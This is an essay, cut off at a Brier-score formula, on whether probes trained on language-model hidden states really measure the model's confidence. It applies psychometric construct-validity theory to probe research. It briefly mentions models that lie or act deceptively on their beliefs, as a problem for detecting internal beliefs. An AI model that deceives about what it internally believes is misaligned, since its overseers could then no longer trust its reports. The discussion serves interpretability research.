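# Do Probes Measure a Language Model's Confidence? Construct Validity for Claims about Internal Uncertainty

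## What is claimed when a probe is said to read a model's confidence?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They answer fluently whether they are right or wrong, so researchers have looked for a number that could help users judge when to doubt an answer. As the model processes a question, it produces long lists of numbers internally at every step. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to turn one of these lists into a probability that the answer is right.

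Papers often describe that probability as the model's confidence. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses the name "confidence probe" for a classifier trained only on the model's internal activations and correctness labels. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) goes further and presents the probe's output as better-calibrated confidence than the figure the model gives when asked. Saying that a classifier reads the model's confidence claims more than saying that it predicts errors, because it implies that the confidence was in the model before anyone built the classifier. Supporting the stronger claim requires what psychologists call construct validity, which is evidence that a score measures the quantity in its name.

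### One question, followed through a model

Take the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", to which the correct answer is Thomas Jefferson. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component with the name attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component, the MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. The layer adds both results to the vector it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as

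$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where ℓ is the number of the layer. The vector at one token and one layer is a hidden state. There are a lot of them. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals researchers can inspect, the final layer is number 61, so a question of ten tokens leaves more than six hundred hidden states, any of which a probe could use.

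Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a hidden state at the question mark cannot depend on an answer the model has yet to write. A hidden state at the line break after "Thomas Jefferson" can depend on that answer. Two probes on the same model may differ only in which of these positions they use. A probe at the question mark predicts whether the model will answer correctly, while a probe at the line break assesses the answer it wrote.

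After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. "Thomas" might get 0.6 and "John" 0.2. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The probe sits to one side of all this and changes nothing. In its commonest form, the linear probe, it computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

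Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the output depends only on how far along that direction h lies. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a probe of this form at each layer. To fit the probe, researchers have the model answer many questions, mark each answer against a key, and adjust w and b until p matches the marks as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on questions they held back.

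Some probes are more elaborate, such as the "confidence probe" in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, which is a small transformer, the type of network that language models are built on, and takes in hidden states from every reasoning step so far. Barez and colleagues advise using simple probes where possible, because a powerful probe may compute the property itself from loosely related information. Its success would then be little evidence of what the model had already computed.

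### Confidence and certainty

Confidence here means the model's own estimate, if it has one, of the probability that its answer is correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) takes essentially this definition from neuroscience. The estimate concerns only the answer the model chose, and it can be badly off, so a model can have high confidence in a false answer.

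Certainty is a broader notion than confidence, covering how probability is spread over all the options. Suppose one model gives Jefferson 0.55 and each of Adams, Monroe and Washington 0.15, while another gives Jefferson 0.55 and Adams 0.45. If both answer "Jefferson" and these figures are their estimates, both have a confidence of 0.55, but their certainty differs. The usual measure of spread is entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and grows as the probabilities become more even. It is about 1.7 bits for the first model and 1.0 for the second. If the second model answered "Adams" instead, its entropy would be the same, but its confidence would be 0.45.

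This distinction matters because much of the literature on "uncertainty" measures spread and then compares it with numbers about a single answer. The two are usually correlated, so a probe could be tracking either one.

### Four numbers that stand in for confidence

Nobody can look up a model's confidence directly. Researchers work with four substitutes.

The output probability takes almost no extra computation to obtain, since the model has already computed a probability for each token it wrote, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities large models gave to the letters were close to how often those options were right. Output probability is harder to interpret when the model answers in its own words.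 "Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" mean the same thing, but the model's probability is divided between them, so a low probability for one answer may reflect uncertainty only about the phrasing, not about which president is correct.

Stated confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is, either a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B a question and its own earlier answer, asked it to choose a confidence class, and converted each class to the midpoint of its numerical range. Kadavath and colleagues used a hybrid measure called P(True). They asked a model whether a proposed answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to the option "True". P(True) is therefore the output probability of a judgement about an answer, not of the answer itself.

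To measure sampling agreement, researchers ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers match. An example prompt in Kadavath and colleagues lists five attempts at the third-president question, of which two are Jefferson: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington. With longer answers, researchers also have to decide which ones mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) draw ten answers, group two together when each implies the other, and compute the entropy over the groups. Strictly, this entropy measures certainty, since the five attempts above have the same entropy whichever president the model finally gives as its answer. It also misses any mistake that the model repeats every time,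 as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

The other three need no answer key in raw form, but a probe of the usual kind has to be trained on a large number of answers already marked right or wrong.

Researchers often compare these numbers as rival measures of one quantity. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares the Brier scores of six "confidence signals", including answer frequency, entropy and two probes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. After rescaling, the six scores range from 0.184, for the linear probe, to 0.198. Signals with similar Brier scores can still assign low confidence to different answers, so these results don't show that all six measure the same quantity.

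### How researchers score a signal, and how they interfere with one

Two other common scores are AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a method gives and the observed frequencies. Kadavath and colleagues compute it by dividing predictions equally among ten bins and comparing the average probability with the observed frequency in each bin.

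Either score can be excellent while the other is poor. If a model is right half the time, a probe that outputs 0.51 for every right answer and 0.49 for every wrong one has a perfect AUROC but a very poor calibration error of 0.49. For the same model, a probe that outputs 0.5 for every answer has no calibration error but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Milder cases occur in real data. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe trained only on trivia questions could still rank answers to mathematics problems, but its probabilities were on the wrong scale.

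Both scores compare a signal with the answer key. To find out what a signal does inside the model, researchers have to change the model's hidden states and see how its output changes. Steering adds a chosen vector to hidden states while the model runs, and patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run.

### Where the idea came from

The early work used models that are now far behind the best. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues collected thirty answers to each trivia question and trained a model to predict, from the question alone, what share of them would be correct. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". Because they retrained the entire model, P(IK) is not a probe on a fixed model, and the training may have created the quantity it measures. The same year Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, set out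 to find what models know as distinct from what they say. Without using an answer key, they completed each yes–no question both ways and searched the hidden states for a direction that gave the two opposite statements probabilities that add up to one but are not both one half. Their probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted outputs. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on hidden states to output the probability that a statement is true, and adopted the strong reading in their title. In later tests, probes of this kind often failed on unfamiliar material.

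### Four claims in one phrase

"The probe reads the model's confidence" can mean at least four things, and the sections that follow test them in turn.

1. A probe can predict from hidden states whether an answer is correct.
2. The prediction uses information specific to this model, beyond how hard the question is for models in general.
3. A hidden state represents the model's own estimate that its answer is correct.
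4. The model uses that estimate, for instance when it states a confidence or decides whether to answer.

Each claim in the list requires more demanding evidence than the one before it, but a later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, a model might have an estimate of its own correctness that has little relation to whether its answers are correct, yet rely on that estimate all the time. The model would then have confidence in the full sense, but success at predicting correctness would be a poor guide to where in the model that confidence is represented.

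Few dispute that hidden states predict correctness. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the final hidden state as a baseline for their own method, and it had an average AUROC of 0.687 over thirty combinations of task and model. This is well above guessing, though below the 0.790 they got from the entropy of repeated answers.

A probe might manage this by picking up only the question's difficulty. Most models fail on a question about an obscure treaty, so an observer who had never encountered this particular model could predict its failure from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry about P(IK) in a footnote. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) offers some support for it. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once difficulty was included. They still separated right from wrong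 answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot do. A probe might also pick up clues from the written answer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the strongest detector without access to hidden states uses eleven features of the text, such as the number and length of its sentences.

Predicting whether an answer is correct differs from measuring the model's own estimate that it is correct. Suppose a model wrongly answers "John Adams" every time, with a high output probability, and states that it is 95% sure. If it has an internal estimate, that estimate is presumably high too. A perfect predictor of correctness should output a number near 0, while a perfect measure of confidence should output one near 0.95. Training a probe against an answer key rewards the number near 0. The model may also have no single estimate, and *Not One Belief* (2026)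 treats the probe's readout and the model's stated confidence as separate signals.

A model may hold a genuine internal estimate of its confidence without using it. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and they count "the model uses this" among the conclusions that a probe alone cannot support. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise hold that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. Evidence of use has to come from interventions such as steering or patching. Kumaran and colleagues provide some. When they added a high-confidence vector to Gemma's hidden state at the line break just after an answer, the model went on to state higher confidence in that answer.

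## What does construct validity demand of a measurement?

A test can be useful even if nobody knows what it measures. An employer may find that applicants who do well at a puzzle with wooden blocks turn out to be good machinists. The employer only needs the score to predict later performance. Psychologists call the outcome being predicted the criterion. To check the test, they record the score and the criterion for the same people and compute the correlation, which is 0 if the two have no linear relation and 1 if they rise together along a straight line.

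A test score needs interpretation once someone claims that it measures a particular trait. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if X is only used to predict sweating. It does if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Academic ambition could explain the sweating, but it fits poorly with these other results.

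A probe's AUROC against an answer key has the same limit as the sweat figure. It shows how well the probe predicts which answers are correct, but not whether the probe measures confidence. Anxiety is a construct in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, a postulated attribute assumed to affect test performance. They call for construct validation whenever no available criterion fully defines the attribute. Confidence meets this condition because no answer key records it.

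### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl put a theory in the place of the missing criterion. To explain what anxiety is, on their view, is to state the laws in which it occurs, some linking it to other constructs and some to things people can observe. They call the whole system a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. The laws can be statistical and the network sketchy, but it has to yield predictions, and it has to be explicit enough for other researchers to accept or reject. For a language model's confidence, it might include these laws:

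- Answers in which the model has high confidence are right more often than answers in which it has low confidence, though not always.
- A confident model tends to give the same answer again when asked again.
- Confidence tends to be lower on difficult questions, but it varies among questions of equal difficulty.
- The model states a higher figure when its confidence is higher.
- Raising the confidence, and nothing else, makes the model less likely to decline to answer.

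The claim that a probe measures confidence gains support each time the probe's output behaves as one of these laws predicts. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to predictions about very different kinds of behaviour, so a probe that predicts correctness on one set of trivia questions gains little further support from doing so on nine more. They also warn that a correlation can be too high. Intelligence grows with age in childhood, but a test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect as a measure of intelligence. Likewise, a confidence probe that tracked difficulty that closely would be suspect as a measure of confidence.

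Suppose a probe gives 0.3 for an answer, but the model reports being 95% sure. Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations for a failed prediction like this. The probe may not measure confidence, the theoretical network may be wrong (perhaps models don't report their confidence faithfully), or the experiment may have been flawed. The conflict alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. A researcher who revises the network has to test the revision on new data, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that one who habitually concludes "so much the worse for the theory" is on the way to delusion.

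A new measure in the network can also come to be trusted more than the one it was first checked against. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer. People first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Thermometers then proved better than touch, because different observers got the same readings, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time, and the kinetic theory of gases eventually explained these regularities. A probe could in principle become a better measure than stated confidence in the same way, even if researchers had trained it on stated confidence. Like the thermometer with its steady melting points, it would need to show some regularity in the model's behaviour more clearly than stated confidence does.

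### Two methods and two traits

Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that psychologists must meet a simpler requirement before testing a trait's network of relations to other traits. They need some assurance that their instruments measure the trait at all, because every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. When people rate others on a questionnaire, for instance, a good overall impression of someone raises all of that person's ratings. An early study had found a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices, which is implausibly high for the traits themselves.

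Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Campbell and Fiske distinguish it from reliability, which is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, though they see the two as ends of a continuum. Two linear probes trained on the same correctness labels at neighbouring layers are close to the reliability end, so their agreement is weak evidence about what either one measures. Agreement between a probe and how consistently the model answers when asked repeatedly would be stronger evidence.

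Discriminant evidence shows that a measure differs from measures of other things. An early test of social intelligence failed because it lacked this evidence. Three of its subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, so psychologists had no grounds for treating what the test measured as a separate ability.

Campbell and Fiske get both kinds of evidence at once by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and tabulating every correlation in a matrix. The example below is a matrix for a confidence probe, with invented numbers. Researchers compute four scores for each of 1,000 questions that one model has answered.

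- Confidence by probe comes from a linear probe trained to predict whether the answer is correct.
- Difficulty by probe comes from a second linear probe on the same hidden states, trained to predict how many other models miss the question.
- Confidence by sampled behaviour is sampling agreement with the model's original answer.
- Difficulty by sampled behaviour is the share of wrong answers from a fresh group of models that played no part in the training.

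The difficulty scores are reversed in sign, so that high means easy and the expected correlations are positive. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Confidence, probe | Difficulty, probe | Confidence, sampled | Difficulty, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Difficulty, probe | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| Confidence, sampled | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| Difficulty, sampled | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

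The two confidence measures correlate at 0.45, which is far beyond chance with 1,000 questions. But the table also shows that the confidence probe correlates at 0.55 with how well other models do on the same questions, so other models' performance predicts the probe's output better than the model's own repeated answers do. A paper that reported only the first correlation could present it as validation. Campbell and Fiske held that a measure should agree more with another measure of its own trait than with a different trait measured differently. They thought this requirement almost too obvious to state, but found that published tests often failed it.

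They also want the same-trait correlation to exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Here the first is 0.45 and the second is 0.80, so the probe fails this comparison. Few of the psychological measures they surveyed passed it, so failing it alone would not be unusual. But calling a probe a "confidence probe" is not justified if it fails both comparisons.

The 0.80 needs careful interpretation, since a sensible model would be less confident on difficult questions and the network predicts a positive correlation. But confidence and difficulty correlate only 0.40 and 0.55 when the methods differ. The rise to 0.80 when both scores come from probes suggests that the probes share something besides the two traits, perhaps a reliance on how familiar the question looks. Campbell and Fiske's scheme also checks whether the traits relate to one another in the same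 pattern whatever the method, but this would require a third trait.

Sampling agreement might also explain the low figure of 0.45, because it is high for any mistake the model makes consistently. When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske consider three explanations: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The third is plausible for a language model, since the tendency to repeat an answer and the tendency to call it certain may have separate sources.

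### How noise lowers a correlation

Random error can make two good measures look unrelated. If a model has a 60% chance of answering "Jefferson" on each attempt, the count in ten attempts will average six, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Sampling agreement will therefore vary between batches of ten even though the model hasn't changed. A probe's output may vary similarly when somebody rewords the question.

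To correct for this, psychologists treat each score as a true score plus random error, and define reliability as the share of the score's variance that comes from the true score. If the errors in two measures are independent, they add to the variance of each without adding to the covariance between them. It follows that

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$$

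Two measures with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 can correlate at most 0.65, the square root of the product, even if they measure exactly the same quantity. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then imply a respectable true correlation of 0.69. In the matrix above, the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.80, so the ceiling is 0.85. The same 0.45 corrects to only 0.53 there, so noise explains little of that probe's low correlation.

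The formula assumes independent errors, but the same incidental details of wording can affect two probes on one hidden state and raise their correlation instead of lowering it. Campbell and Fiske saw this in ratings, where errors are correlated within a method but mostly not across methods. The formula is therefore safer for comparing a probe with sampled answers than for comparing two probes.

### Validity as a property of interpretations

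Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, built a general theory on that idea, treating validity as a property of a score's meaning and of the actions people base on it. A probe can therefore support one interpretation and not another. A clinic that sends every answer scoring below 0.7 to a doctor needs evidence that the probe catches errors, while a researcher who writes that the model "knew it was wrong" needs a different kind of evidence.

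Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow. A probe trained on short trivia answers might respond to familiar names and miss the uncertainty that arises in a long calculation. In construct-irrelevant variance, the score also reflects something outside the construct, as when a history exam is so densely written that it partly tests reading. What counts as irrelevant depends on the interpretation. Messick points out that the reading component is legitimate if the exam is used only to predict success at work that itself involves heavy reading. Similarly, a probe can legitimately use question difficulty to predict errors, but difficulty contaminates a score that is supposed to measure the model's confidence in its own answer.

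Since scores depend on the items and the setting as well as on whoever takes the test, Messick treats it as a standing empirical question whether their meaning carries over to new groups and contexts. The technical name for that property is measurement invariance. Writing s for the probe's score, c for the model's confidence and g for the topic or wording, invariance holds if

$$P(s \mid c, g) = P(s \mid c)$$

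Invariance requires that questions on which the model is equally confident get the same distribution of scores, whether they concern history or algebra. The average scores for the two subjects can still differ, because the model may be less confident in algebra. This makes invariance hard to test when nobody can observe c. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe kept its ranking but lost its calibration when moved from trivia to mathematics. Comparing its scores with the answer key can't show whether the probe broke invariance or accurately measured confidence that was itself badly calibrated in mathematics.

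The measurement theorist Michael Kane refined Messick's view by asking for the evidence and assumptions behind each step from score to interpretation and use. With a probe, we might generalize from its outputs on test questions to questions in general, then infer something about the model's confidence, then base a decision on that inference. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026), Kane agreed that inferences about theoretical constructs usually also need the support of a nomological network.

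### Validity as a matter of cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that validity theory had lost sight of whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In their view, correlations and consequences may matter for other reasons, but they don't define validity. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, also propose a causal concept and confine validity to measurement.

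For a probe to measure confidence, the model's confidence must affect the hidden state, and the hidden state must affect the probe's output. The second link is unusually easy to establish because the output is a known function of the hidden state, so any change along the probe's direction changes the output. Whether the model's confidence causes such changes is an open question. To test this, an experimenter could give the model a reference text that supports its answer, which ought to raise its confidence, and check whether the output rises too. Because hidden states respond to any change in the input, the experiment would also need a control text of similar length and vocabulary that doesn't indicate whether the answer is true.

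Borsboom and colleagues' condition concerns the link from the attribute to the measurement. Steering experiments such as Kumaran and colleagues' test a different link, from the hidden state to what the model writes. They bear on the condition only if the hidden state the researchers changed is itself the model's estimate.

Suppose a probe's output is related to sampling agreement, stated confidence and refusals as the nomological network predicts, but the model contains no estimate of its own correctness, only scattered cues, such as familiar names, that influence each behaviour separately. Cronbach and Meehl could call the output confidence for as long as the predictions held. Messick could approve the probe for sorting answers. Borsboom and colleagues would have to reject it as a measure of confidence, because the estimate it is supposed to measure does not exist.

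Now suppose a genuine internal estimate drives a second probe, but the estimate is so poor that it hardly predicts errors. Borsboom and colleagues would call this probe valid. The clinic would have no use for it, and a follower of Cronbach and Meehl would want some confirmed predictions, for instance about refusals, before calling it valid.

### Validity theory in AI evaluation

AI researchers have applied these ideas mainly to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks that found widespread failures of basic construct validity. It proposes treating paraphrase, role-play instructions and translation as "methods" in Campbell and Fiske's sense, so that a change in a model's score when a question is reworded counts as method variance.

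Freiesleben compares the accounts as foundations for claims that models can reason or understand other minds, and chooses the nomological one. He considers the causal account too demanding because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and research on model internals has mostly isolated mechanisms for much narrower behaviours. Messick and Kane's inferential account avoids that problem, but he thinks it does little to clarify what reasoning is. He recommends drawing up the nomological network before building the benchmark, starting from well-tested theories of human abilities. If the results conflict with the network, he would usually doubt the benchmark first, because benchmark design methods are still immature.

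Freiesleben's case against the causal account is weaker for probes than for benchmarks. A benchmark score summarises behaviour, which one can describe as good reasoning without claiming anything about what is inside the model, but saying that a probe reads the model's confidence is already a claim about what is inside. Confidence in a particular answer is also much narrower than reasoning, and closer in scale to the mechanisms researchers have found. Borsboom and colleagues held that correlations are never enough, and Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure would at least produce them. The network of expected correlations can therefore rule out bad probes, but it cannot confirm that an internal estimate exists.

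In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias often agreed only weakly with one another. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, so the labels did not mark separable abilities. A benchmark's scoring method predicted its correlations with other benchmarks better than its concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 for scoring method and 0.138 for concept.

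As in the invented matrix, scores for gender bias and racial bias from one benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same kind of bias from two benchmarks. The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered, and a model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. The method also supported some labels, clearly separating benchmarks for refusing harmful requests from benchmarks for refusing harmless ones, as their designers had intended.

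Desai and colleagues correlated scores across models, and they acknowledge that general ability may inflate the correlations by raising a strong model's scores on every benchmark. Validating one model's probe requires correlating measures across questions, where the likely confounder is difficulty. Easy questions tend to produce high probe outputs, consistent answers and high stated confidence, so these measures could agree even if none of them reflected an estimate inside the model.

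### Four conditions for a belief inside a model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) start from hidden states instead of test scores. Economists can elicit a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a language model can't receive a payout and may not value one. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter everything inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask what would make an internal representation count as a belief, including a belief held to some degree. Confidence fits this scheme as the model's degree of belief that its own answer is correct. They set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser extent.

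**Accuracy.** The probe's readings should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because true beliefs would explain the model's success, which is part of the reason to attribute beliefs to it. They considered requiring only beliefs that are reasonable given the training data, but decided that this would be too hard to check. In psychometric terms, accuracy is criterion evidence, and it has the usual weakness that the probe may have learned something that coincides with truth. On any set of well-settled facts, for example, true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online.

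**Coherence.** Degrees of belief should roughly obey the laws of probability and should not change when a sentence is rephrased. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Jefferson was the third president", it should give about 0.1 to the denial. This requirement comes partly from theories of rational belief and partly from the practical problem that nobody could say what a model believes if the reading changed with the wording. Consistency across rephrasings is a form of reliability, and the requirement about probabilities resembles a law in Cronbach and Meehl's network. Coherence can be checked without knowing which sentences are true, but a probe could also pass the check by tracking another property, such as whether most Westerners believe the sentence.

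**Uniformity** requires one decoding method to work across subjects. This is close to measurement invariance, and Herrmann and Levinstein justify it by its usefulness. Researchers most want to read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves, which they can do only if a probe trained on settled questions also works on those. A model might instead track truth with a different representation for each subject, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. Herrmann and Levinstein expect the condition to become easier to meet as decoding methods improve.

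**Use.** The model should draw on the representation when deciding what to write, because beliefs guide action. In their example, a model recommends an umbrella for the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model recommends a newspaper instead, they have some evidence of use. The test is harder for belief than for grammar, where changing a noun from plural to singular has an obvious expected effect on the verb. The expected effect of changing a belief is less obvious, because an honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs but would act on them in opposite ways.

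Herrmann and Levinstein differ most clearly from Borsboom and colleagues in their condition that the model use what the probe measures. On Borsboom and colleagues' causal account, a probe could validly measure an internal estimate that no later computation uses, because the estimate only has to affect the probe's score. Herrmann and Levinstein would hesitate to call such an estimate a belief.

None of the four conditions directly requires the discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske insisted on, though coherence supplies a little of it. If researchers show the model "Jefferson" and then "Adams" as answers to the same question, its degrees of belief in the two should add up to no more than one. This test would catch a probe that had learned only that the question is easy, because such a probe would give both answers a high number. But a probe that had learned how popular each answer is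 among people in general could still pass, so researchers would also have to measure popularity separately and enter it in the matrix as a rival trait.

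## Why is predicting correct answers not the same as measuring confidence?

Accuracy is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions, but it is often the only one researchers check before they call a probe's output confidence. They train the probe on correctness labels, pick the layer where it predicts those labels best, and test it on more correctness labels. None of these steps uses the model's own estimate of whether its answer is correct, so none can show whether the probe measures that estimate. Researchers use correctness in place of a direct measure of the model's confidence, which nobody has. Psychologists call this difficulty the criterion problem.

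### From the label to the conclusion

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model trained to forecast news events, such as where a court hearing will take place. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the answer would turn out correct, and they introduce these probes as a way to read the model's "confidence directly from its internal state". The probe and the stated probabilities separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, both with an AUROC of 0.76, but the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. They conclude that the model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". This would follow only if the probe's output were the model's own confidence. The experiment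 supports the description they use elsewhere for the probes' outputs, "calibrated correctness estimates".

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also treats predicted correctness as confidence. In a single sentence, it calls the probe's output a "teacher confidence estimate" and defines it as the predicted probability of correctness. Its conclusion is more careful and claims only that probes recover "confidence-related information", which need not be an estimate of confidence.

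*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence in a footnote as "the model's internal representation of correctness", and its conclusion mentions only correctness. Its main labels come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Cho and colleagues recorded hidden states while models processed right and wrong answers from the dataset. The models had not chosen these answers, so the probe could not be measuring confidence in their own answers. With Qwen2-7B, a small open model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, while P(True) reached 0.64. Cho and colleagues explain the gap by saying that when a model confidently asserts a misconception, its output reflects "the belief rather than its correctness". But a measure of the model's confidence should also reflect that belief, and so do badly on the same questions. Unless the model also has a second,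 more accurate estimate, the probe's success is evidence that it measures something other than confidence.

Other researchers also distinguish predicting correctness from measuring confidence. An appendix to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests whether probes read truth or confidence, using the half of the items where each model's yes-or-no probability was furthest from 0.5. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of these confident judgements were wrong, the probes' AUROC exceeded that of the model's own probability by a median of 0.18 or 0.30, depending on the type of probe. The paper interprets this as a sign that the probe carries information the output lacks. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes its probes as "explicitly fitted to predict correctness" and uses the term "confidence measures" only for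 quantities computed from output probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict correctness and another to predict stated confidence. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) likewise uses separate probes for the model's verdict on its answer, for whether it changes that answer, and for correctness.

### Two hundred questions

A probe can score well on the usual metrics without having any information about confidence. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 easy and 100 hard, and gets 90 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones right. A probe detects only which group a question belongs to from the hidden states, and it outputs 0.9 for every easy question and 0.3 for every hard one.

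Its calibration error is zero, since 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right and so are 30% of those it scores at 0.3. To get its AUROC, pair each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones, which makes 9,600 pairs. In 90 × 70 = 6,300 of them, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong answer is to a hard one, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 30 × 10 = 300 it ranks them the wrong way round. In the other 3,000 pairs both answers come from the same group and tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore

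$$\frac{6300 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 3000}{9600} \approx 0.81$$

Every answer in a group has the same score, so the AUROC within each group is 0.5. The probe's score provides no information about an individual answer beyond the difficulty of the question.

Real probes do somewhat better than this. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a linear probe on Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.015 on trivia questions, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. The researchers also sampled ten answers to each question, so they could test whether the probe separated right from wrong answers to the same question. On this test, the AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for a second model. It was lower than the AUROC over all answers together on every dataset. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, it did about as well as picking the most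 common one. They conclude that the probe mainly identifies which questions the model tends to answer correctly, but they still use it as a source of confidence.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes several things together. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives a formula for separating them that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

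$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\big[(p-\pi(p))^2\big]}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{E\big[(\pi(p)-\bar\pi)^2\big]}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

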